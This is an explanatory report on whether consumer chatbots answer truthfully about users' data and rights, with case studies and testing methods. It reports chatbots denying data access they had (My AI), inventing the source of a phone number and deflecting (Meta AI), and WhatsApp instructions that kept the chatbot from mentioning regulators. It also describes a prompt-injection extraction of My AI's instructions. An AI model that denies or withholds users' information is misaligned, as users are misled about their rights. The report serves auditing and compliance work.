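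These results favour dialogue that draws on facts the user can check. Slack, Krishna, Lakkaraju and colleagues built such a system in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2023). A language model translates the user's question into a formal query, ordinary software runs the query on the system that made the prediction, and the result goes into the reply. The language model can still misread the question, but it doesn't make up the reason. In their study, 73% of health workers said they would use the system over existing tools to understand a disease-prediction model, though this measures only preference.

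The refund assistant can work the same way. If the user asks "What if I'd asked a week earlier?", the software reruns the rule with 2 December as the date and reports that the refund would have gone through. If the user then mentions the unanswered e-mail, the assistant can pass that to the reviewer with the decision record. The record doesn't include the reason the limit is 30 days and not 60, so if the user asks about that, the assistant should say so and pass the question to a person.

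## What investigations of consumer chatbots found

The refund company can check an invented reason against its own decision record, but users of real chatbots have no such record. Most of the known false or restricted answers were discovered because a journalist, a student or a software company noticed a contradiction. Courts and regulators have acted against several chatbot companies over their written notices and their legal grounds for using data, but none seems to have ruled on a false statement a chatbot made about its own data access.

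### Snapchat's My AI and users' locations

My AI is a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat and runs on OpenAI's models. Snap launched it for paying subscribers in February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April, according to the timeline in the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). Two days after the wider launch, Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, described screenshots that had drawn more than a million views. In them, My AI told a user that it didn't know their location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison got similar results themselves.

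David An, a student and software developer in Illinois, had found a likely reason My AI denied knowing users' locations. He used prompt injection, asking My AI to ignore its previous instructions and show him their first lines. The text it returned contained the user's city and local time, along with an instruction not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". Whenever An asked My AI if it knew his location, it replied, "I do not have access to your location information".

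Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap seemed to have instructed My AI to deny having access to the user's location, but the sentence An found only discourages the model from bringing up the city, and a direct question about location surely makes the city relevant. Snap may have meant the sentence as a rule about tone, since a chatbot that keeps naming the user's town would be unsettling. In that case, the model probably applied the rule too broadly when it denied having access. An's evidence also depends on My AI having reproduced its instructions accurately, but models usually copy text in their context well, and Snap did not dispute the wording in either of its public replies.

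Snap first told Fortune that My AI might give location-based responses if the user had granted Snapchat permission, and that an experimental chatbot can occasionally be wrong. On 26 April, Snap wrote in *An Explainer* (2023) that My AI collected no new location data, could use a location only if the user already shared it with Snapchat, and could find nearby places through the app's map. Snap had also updated My AI to make clear whether it had access to a user's location.

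Snap did not explain why My AI had denied having the information. It did say that My AI may take a little time to register that a user has stopped sharing their location. This delay could cause the same error again, because the model's context would still include the user's city after their settings had changed. To avoid the error, the example assistant's software should check both the settings and the context before it answers a question about location, and mention any copy of the city that is still in use.

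Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that it was "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to describe its privacy settings straightforwardly, though she did not regard the denials as lies. She advised users to keep reading privacy statements, which is sensible but leaves them to discover the contradiction themselves.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation into My AI in June 2023. Its *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) explains that the ICO was concerned that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's risks. The investigation was not into these answers. Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a company to complete a written impact assessment before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires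 the company to consult the regulator before it starts. On 6 October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice that alleged breaches of both articles.

Snap then revised its assessment. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), dated 21 May, found that the version of 22 November 2023 complied with Article 35 and that Snap had not infringed Article 36. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *Snap My AI*, the new version examined how generative AI differed from Snap's earlier technology, including its effect on the amount of special category data. It also covered the risks to users aged 13 to 17 in more detail. The earlier versions had described an unmitigated high risk to children, but the ICO accepted Snap's evidence that this statement was an error.

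The ICO did not consider whether My AI complied with other parts of data-protection law, so the outcome of its investigation is not a finding for or against what My AI told users about their location.

### Instructions to WhatsApp's support chatbot

Evidence of deliberate limits on what a chatbot says about privacy rights is much stronger for Meta's WhatsApp. In October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. Redact's founder, Saltman (2026), reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that 80 of the 545 pages linked from the help centre contained such text, in 102 blocks. Most of it was harmless. For example, some blocks explained where to request a refund, and one was an instruction to the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

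Two blocks of hidden text limited what users could learn about their rights. The first was on the page about deleting an account. Users can do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. In a visible note, WhatsApp told people who had lost access that it deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and generally deletes inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the US. The hidden text repeated these periods and included the instruction, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

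The second block was on the page about reporting and blocking. It applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy. It was also not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to send people with legal questions to a qualified professional.

WhatsApp gives users fuller information in its privacy policy for Europe. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) quotes the passages stating that users can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another authority and always have the right to request erasure.

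Redact profits from people's worries about their data, so independent confirmation matters. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that WIRED's journalists found the instructions in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, and that Meta removed the text after WIRED contacted the company. Cornelißen's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) notes that the sentence about regulators is missing from the archived copy of 18 October.

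WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The bug doesn't explain why WhatsApp wrote the instructions, and in the statements that these reports quote, WhatsApp doesn't say whether its chatbot still receives them. It is also not known whether the chatbot ever followed them, because Redact read the instructions but didn't test the chatbot's answers.

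WhatsApp's reason is partly sound. A model that interprets the GDPR for someone in a dispute may get it wrong, and a company has good reason not to let a chatbot comment on its liability. A rule against legal opinions would deal with both problems and still let the chatbot say "You can complain to a data-protection authority." Article 13 requires the company to tell users this, and it isn't an opinion about anyone's case.

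The account-deletion instructions are harder to defend. Someone who has lost their phone and asks WhatsApp to delete their account may be making an erasure request under Article 17, which a company must normally answer within a month. WhatsApp might be able to justify refusing a particular request on the grounds that someone who no longer controls the number could be an impostor. But under Article 12(4), a company that refuses must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator. If the person gets only the chatbot's reply, the hidden text forbade something the law requires.

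The instruction not to cite the privacy policy could also leave questions about the support chat itself unanswered. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) describes a March 2026 change to the policy. People who contact customer service now also share details such as the app version and error codes, and those who use the integrated chatbot send log and usage information to Meta. A user who mentioned a lawyer and then asked what data the chat collected would have triggered the instruction.

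The example company can keep its assistant out of legal disputes without hiding anyone's rights. Its instruction could read:

> Do not give an opinion on whether we have broken the law. If the user mentions a privacy right, a regulator, a lawyer or a court, show the fixed text about rights.

The software then displays text that a person has written and checked:

> You can ask us for a copy of your data or ask us to delete them, even if you can't log in. You can write to our privacy team here. You can also complain to one of the data-protection authorities listed on this page. We can't advise you on a legal claim.

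No regulator seems to have announced an inquiry into the WhatsApp instructions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, WhatsApp's lead regulator, did not mention them in its December statement on AI agents.

### Meta AI and a stranger's phone number

Meta's general-purpose assistant, Meta AI, is also available in WhatsApp. In June 2025, Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in England, asked it for the helpline of the train company TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the mobile number of a private individual unconnected to the company, as The Guardian's *‘It’s terrifying’: WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user’s number* (2025) reported. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), classifies the case as a malfunction that led to a privacy breach.

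When Smethurst challenged the number, the chatbot tried to change the subject. It also gave conflicting accounts of where the number came from, saying at one point that it came from a database and at another that it had made up the digits. Meta said that the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. It also said that it did not train Meta AI on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

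*To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline* (Belanger, 2025) raised the possibility that Meta had trained the assistant to tell white lies when users object. A simpler explanation is that a model producing digits from its weights has no record of where they came from, so it generates another plausible source each time the user asks. The assistant made up both of its accounts of the number's origin, even if one happened to be close to the truth.

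Smethurst could not have settled the matter by asking more questions, and the number's owner had no conversation in which to ask any. A company can reduce the risk by having its software look up business numbers in a directory and show the source next to the result. If a number did not come from a lookup, the assistant should say it has no record of the source and offer a way to report the error.

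A model also has no information about data that leave through the web page around the chat. *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026), a blog post by the law firm KREMER LEGAL, summarises a study of nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by the research institute IMDEA Networks. On three of the nine websites, automatically generated summaries of chats reached third parties. On five, third parties could open entire chats through permanent links when the chat's address was public. The study found trackers from companies including Google, Meta and TikTok. If a user asked "Who else can see this chat?", the company would have to answer from an up-to-date list of the trackers on its pages.

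### Rulings on notices and consent

Snap shows people a notice that they must confirm before they first use My AI. The full text is in *33 O 120/24* (2026), a September judgment by the regional court in Cologne (Landgericht Köln). Snap explains in the notice that it keeps chats with My AI until the user deletes them, and that My AI can use the information people give it to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including ads. Snap also states there that My AI can use the user's location if they share it with Snapchat. Anyone who remembered the sentence about location would have had better information than My AI gave An, though Snap may have added that sentence after his test.

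The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) objected to the advertising and sued the Snap company that contracts with German users. The court ordered that company to stop using personal data from My AI for advertising in the way the notice described without a legal basis. Each violation can cost the company up to €250,000. In October, Hesse (2026) reported in *Landgericht Köln* that the judgment was not yet final.

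Snap argued that it processed only non-sensitive data. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, it also argued that people who told My AI about their health or beliefs did so against Snap's advice and were forcing the data on the company. That advice was on a sub-page of Snap's privacy site. The court considered it a non-binding tip that most users would never see, while My AI's greeting invited them to ask "all kinds of questions". The court held that the special protection for sensitive data applies whether or not a company wants to receive them.

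The court also found that tapping "Okay" under the notice was not consent. Snap could not rely on its legitimate interests either, because it had not told users about those interests when it collected the data, as de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026) explains. A gap in a privacy notice can therefore both breach the duty to inform people and remove the company's legal basis for using the data.

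This matters for the example assistant, which estimates the user's city on the basis of legitimate interests. Its sign-up message mentions local results, but only the full notice gives the legal basis. The ruling does not prove that this is unlawful, but a sentence such as "We rely on our legitimate interest in giving you local results" would be easy to add.

Snap told the court that advertising in My AI was contextual, meaning that it depended on the current conversation and not on a profile of the user, but its notice told users that it personalised ads. At least one of these descriptions was misleading, unless the notice was referring to ads elsewhere in the app. Snap also acknowledged in its written defence that it used people's messages to decide whether to show an ad in My AI and which one. The court concluded from this that Snap did process the messages for advertising.

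Lower Saxony's data-protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), publicly warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots on 1 October, two weeks after the judgment. The warning was not an order against a particular company.

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's regulator announced a decision about an app, which it did not name, that lets people create personalised chatbots (Autorité de protection des données, *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). After a complaint, the regulator found that the company had not been transparent enough about how it used conversations to run and train the chatbots, and that it had trained its models on sensitive data without explicit consent.

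The company updated its privacy policy for ordinary data during the proceedings. The regulator reprimanded it and gave it four months to correct its use of sensitive data for training and the information it gives users about that use. After that, it must pay €1,000 a day for each failing it has not corrected. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

The Belgian regulator accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations under its legitimate interests, partly because users could reasonably expect it. The Cologne court relied on an EU ruling that treats a whole set of data as sensitive if a company collected sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them. Together, the two decisions make it important that a company can tell sensitive messages from ordinary ones. A health-data classifier will sometimes miss a user's mention of migraines in a question about train times.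 A company that tells users "We don't train on your health data" needs to know how often its filter fails.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, has imposed the best-known fines. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online. The campaign would have reached people who had never opened ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI might have used for training. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026, so it is a weak precedent.

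The Garante's other case concerned Replika, a companion chatbot made by the US company Luka. In February 2023, the regulator blocked Replika from using Italian users' data because of the risks to children and vulnerable people. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million, again citing a missing legal basis and an inadequate privacy notice.

### Which causes regulators have acted on

The cases have three main causes, although some have more than one. In the table, "model ignorance" means the model lacked the information it needed to answer.

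| Case | Main cause | Action by a regulator or court |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI's accounts of a phone number's source | Model ignorance | None known |
| My AI's denials about location | Company instruction, which the model probably stretched | None known on the denials; the ICO examined only Snap's risk assessment |
| WhatsApp's limits on mentioning regulators and the GDPR | Company instruction | None known |
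| My AI's notice about advertising | Defective notice and no legal basis | Court order in Cologne, not final in October 2026 |
| Belgian chatbot app | Defective notice and no consent for sensitive data | Reprimand and order to comply, with daily penalties |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Defective notice and no adequate legal basis | €15 million fine, reportedly annulled |
| Replika in Italy | Defective notice and no legal basis | €5 million fine |

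All the orders and fines are in the last four rows. This is probably because a defective notice is much easier to prove than a false reply, rather than because regulators care less about what chatbots say than about what companies publish. Every user gets the same notice, and a court can quote it in its judgment. A false reply may be hard to reproduce, and the company can call it an occasional mistake, as Snap did. The lack of decisions on false replies is therefore poor evidence that they are lawful.

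Company instructions fall between the two because they are fixed text, like a notice, but users normally can't see them. Regulators can get them under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets them order a controller to hand over any information they need for their work. With the instructions and a set of chat logs, a regulator could find out what WhatsApp's chatbot told people who had lost their phones, which Redact could not do.

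A company should write its system prompt assuming that a regulator will read it. Someone responsible for privacy should review every line that restricts what the assistant may say about data or rights, including lines in help pages and other text the software adds automatically. WhatsApp's instructions were spread over 80 pages, so a review of the main system prompt alone could have missed them.

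## Testing whether the answers are true and complete

The company has to test the finished product by asking it questions and comparing the replies with its own records, because reading the system prompt can't show what the assistant will say. Reading the prompt can still reveal an instruction to hide people's rights. Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test from an ordinary account.

### The test procedure

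The company creates test accounts with invented data, so nobody has to read real users' chats. It then works through six steps:

1. List every fact the company holds about the account, and mark the ones the model can read.
2. Write questions about each fact in several wordings and in every language the product supports.
3. Switch each data source on and off.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation. Save the reply, the access log and the text the model received.
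5. Compare each claim in the reply with the record.
6. Reset the account, and repeat the test after every change of model, tool or instruction.

The list in step 1 must come from a source other than the records service that composes the assistant's answers. If engineers never connected that service to the billing system, the payment record will be missing from both the answer and a list drawn from the service, so the test will score the incomplete answer as complete. A better starting point is the record of processing activities that Article 30 of the GDPR requires. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025) recommends using it to identify where personal data may be held. Regulators found controllers that searched only their most common databases, and some that seemed unaware that metadata and backups can contain personal data.

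Step 5 needs the access log as well as the settings. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that an agent asked to summarise recent messages may also consult stored preferences and a connected account.

The wording of a question can change the answer. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) planted facts in five commercial assistants and then asked about them. Copilot denied storing a date of birth when asked directly, but disclosed it in reply to a different prompt. The test should therefore include indirect prompts, such as a request to fill in a form that requires a date of birth.

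Language can matter just as much. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run for a month with nine Japanese-speaking colleagues. To merge similar memories, the software split each entry at the spaces and looked for three shared words. This could have worked in English, but Japanese text normally has no spaces, so the software never found a match. It wrote 402 observations about users' habits and kept only 106.

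Lita's users could not see this fault. They rated its memory of past conversations above the midpoint, which was fair because a separate store of facts worked properly. But they rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, even though the store used for that understanding had discarded 73.6% of its observations. User ratings therefore can't replace checking the records.

The example assistant has four sources that can be switched on or off: saved memory, location, the calendar and past chats. Testing with everything on, everything off and each source off by itself gives six settings. Asking ten questions in each setting, in four wordings and three languages, takes 720 conversations. The test needs the "on" settings too, because a model that always denies having access would pass all the "off" ones.

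Ikeda and Ishikawa mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. A claim such as "I chose this café because of your city" would be unresolved, because the access log shows that the model received the city but not how much it affected the choice. The company should report unresolved claims separately rather than count them as correct.

When a reply is wrong, the saved material helps an engineer find the cause. *MemAudit* (2026) points out that a low score on a memory test may not show whether the assistant failed to store a fact, failed to put it in the answer, or gave a correct answer that the grader misread. The engineer can check the store, then the text the model received, then the reply.

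### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of statements in a reply that are true. Recall is the share of held items that the reply includes. The example assistant's unaided answer to "What do you hold about me?" has very different precision and recall.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 14 true statements out of 15 | 93% |
| Recall | 14 items reported out of 20 held | 70% |

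The one false statement is the invented birthday. The count leaves out the opening claim, "Here's everything I have on you", because recall already measures completeness.

Recall matters more for an access request because omissions are harder to notice than errors. A user can see that a birthday is wrong, but nothing in the reply shows that a safety-review log was left out. For a narrow question such as "Did you read my calendar today?", precision matters more because the answer is a single statement, so one error makes the whole answer false.

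Even a better model could not score above 85% by itself, because it can read only 17 of the 20 items. The company should calculate recall against all 20 items to judge the product, and against those 17 to judge the model. The unaided reply scores 82% on the second measure.

An overall figure can also hide the most serious gaps, because it gives the dog's name the same weight as the safety-review log. A reply that left out only the two health memories would score 90%. The company should therefore report recall for each store and check sensitive items separately. Here, recall is 14 out of 14 for saved memory and 0 out of 6 for everything else. For the downloadable copy, the test should compare the exact text.

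### How many replies to test

The 720 conversations can reveal faults in particular settings, but they don't show how often users get wrong answers, because users don't ask every question equally often. The company can estimate this by taking a random sample of privacy questions from real use, removing the personal details and asking the questions on test accounts.

Suppose 12 of 400 replies are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for results that are either right or wrong:

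(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.03, n is the number of replies, 400, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.0348 ± 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096, which gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. If users ask a million such questions, the company should expect about 30,000 wrong replies, but there could plausibly be from 17,000 to 52,000.

A chatbot that makes no errors in a test of 300 replies could still have an error rate of about 1%, or 10,000 wrong replies per million. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 replies would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 replies without an error. The simplest textbook confidence interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it has zero width when every answer is right, which is one reason *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises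 against it for small tests.

Small tests are also poor at showing improvement. If a new model makes 6 errors in 400 instead of 12, its interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.2% and overlaps the old model's. The company can't yet be confident that the new model is better. Asking both models the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive.

These calculations assume that the replies are independent. If the company asks 20 questions 20 times each, it also has 400 replies, but all 12 errors might come from one question about the calendar. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem in tests of models playing games by resampling whole groups of related trials, which typically made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide. A company with a fixed budget learns more by asking new questions than by repeating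 the same ones.

### Checking "I don't have access"

A reply such as "I don't have access to that" is hard to grade because the words don't show whether it is true. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) uses five labels for what an assistant claims to know. Its benchmark simulates 50 people over 15 days, with assistants that remember their conversations. In one part, other people ask an assistant about private facts, and a language model labels the replies.

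The labels also work for questions about a user's own data. In the table, the user asks "What city do you have for me?", and the right answer is Ghent.

| Label | Example reply | If the model has the city | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disclosure | "Ghent." | True | A lucky guess, or a source missing from the log |
| Wrong disclosure | "Bruges." | False | Invented |
| Refusal | "I have it, but I can't share it." | Truthful, but withholds the user's own data | False admission |
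| Don't know | "I don't have access to your location." | False denial | True |
| Other | "Why do you ask?" | No answer | No answer |

Under Zhang and Ma's rules, a reply counts as a refusal only if the assistant indicates that it has the fact and gives a reason related to access for withholding it. "I don't have access" counts as "don't know", even with a remark about respecting privacy. The labelling model is given the question, the private fact and the reply, but not the text the assistant received, so it can't distinguish honest ignorance from a false denial.

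This works for Zhang and Ma's purpose because the benchmark accepts either reply when the person asking has no right to the fact. Users asking about their own data do have that right, so the company must check every "don't know" against the record.

When the four practical memory systems in the benchmark kept a private fact from an unauthorised person, 71.9% of their replies claimed not to know it, and only 0.6% were explicit refusals. Zhang and Ma could inspect one system's search results. For 76.7% of these questions, the ten passages it found did not include the relevant conversation, so "I don't know" would usually have been true. For two of the other systems, they could not distinguish failed searches from deliberate withholding. The percentages come from small open models and invented English conversations, so they don't predict how often a commercial assistant makes false denials.

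The labels need checking. The labelling model matched the majority label on 94% of the 186 replies where at least two of the three human raters agreed. But the raters' agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Translating the instructions can also change the labels. When Ikeda and Ishikawa used a model to check pairs of Lita's memories for redundancy, it labelled 5.8% of the pairs redundant with Japanese instructions and 0.3% with English ones. For privacy answers, ordinary code can compare names, dates and counts, and people can read the replies labelled "don't know".

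### Testing from outside

Someone without access to the logs can give the assistant a fact and check whether it later reports it. The fact should be hard to guess, such as a cat called Thistlewick. The tester mentions the cat by name in an ordinary request, opens a new chat and asks what the assistant remembers. They then ask for the cat's name, and finally for something that would use it, such as a label for the cat's carrier. Repeating the questions from a second account that was never given the name shows whether the assistant could have guessed it.

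To test what the assistant says about location, the tester connects from a known city without naming it, asks whether the assistant knows where they are, and then asks for the nearest pharmacy. If the assistant says no and then gives a local address, it has contradicted itself, as Snapchat's My AI did, and some part of the product must have had the location. But the model may have received the city only when it searched for pharmacies, in which case its denial was true at the time.

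The tester should use the real product. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), outsiders sometimes test a copy because it is faster and cheaper, but its results may not match the real product's. A copy built on a rented model would be especially misleading here. Jarin and colleagues found that the companies' developer interfaces lacked long-term memory, so the researchers wrote software to operate the public websites.

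They ran about 3,800 conversations on free accounts in June and July 2026, using two invented people with 83 kinds of personal detail. They deleted the chats to isolate saved memory, then looked at the memory page if there was one, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail separately. The table shows results for accounts on which they had never asked the assistant to remember anything. Some of the counts are calculated from percentages in the paper.

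| Assistant | Details found by any method | Details in the general answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 26 | 39% |
| Gemini | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Copilot | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| Claude | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Replika | 49 | 35 | 71% |

The last column estimates recall. The estimates are probably too high, because Jarin and colleagues could count only the information they managed to elicit. An assistant may also treat a general question as a request for a summary. Even so, a user who assumed ChatGPT's answer was complete would have missed more than half of the information it could still produce.

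Jarin and colleagues also deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the planted detail in 26.7% of replies to direct questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. OpenAI says it may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days, so the test doesn't prove that it keeps the data permanently. But a retained log would not explain why ChatGPT could still use the data. Copilot's rate was 23.8% in one set of accounts and 1.9% in another, which is a reason for caution about results from only two invented people.

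The same approach can test a data download. For *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), Karnam, Dash and colleagues ran automated accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, logged what the accounts did and compared the logs with the companies' downloads. TikTok's download matched the logs, while Instagram's and YouTube's were missing varying amounts of data.

As Pöhn and Gruschka found with data exports, an outsider can't prove that a reply is complete. It also doesn't prove much if an assistant never mentions Thistlewick, because the company may have stored nothing, or the name may be in a record the model can't read.

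### Evidence to keep and failures that stop a release

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a controller must comply with the data-protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures, and to review and update them where necessary. The GDPR does not give an exhaustive list of what to do, as the consultancy DPO Centre notes. In the UK, the ICO asks for appropriate measures and records in its guidance *Accountability principle*, which is under review because of the 2025 Act.

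For a chatbot that answers privacy questions, useful evidence includes:

- the date of each test and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and privacy notice
- the list of facts, the questions and the settings
- every reply, with its log lines and the text the model received
- the grades, including unresolved claims and human checks
- each failure, the fix, the new test result and the person who approved the release.

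Evidence from invented accounts contains little or no personal data, so the company can keep it while that version of the chatbot is in use and for as long as someone might complain about that version. Records of real access requests need a stricter limit. The EDPB found retention periods for such records ranging from six months to 20 years in the Netherlands alone. It wants controllers to base the period on objective criteria, document their reasons and store these records apart from the person's other data.

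Before it sees the test results, the company should decide which failures will stop a release. A low rate of clumsy answers or unnecessary referrals to the privacy team may be tolerable, but one confirmed case of any of the failures below should be enough to stop the release.

| Failure | Why it should stop the release |
|---|---|
| The assistant denies having data it can read | The user has no reason to ask further |
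| It withholds or denies the right to complain | The law requires the company to tell people about this right |
| It presents an incomplete copy as complete | The user can't see what is missing |
| It reveals another person's private data | The disclosure may itself be a data breach |
| It says it deleted data that remain | The user stops trying to have them deleted |

Even 3,000 replies without an error are consistent with an error rate of 0.1%, so a company might object that no generative model can meet this standard. That is a good reason to use record-based answers and a fixed text about the right to complain. The model can still fail to recognise the question, so the company has to test whether the fixed text appears when someone asks "Who can I report you to?" in every wording and language on its list.
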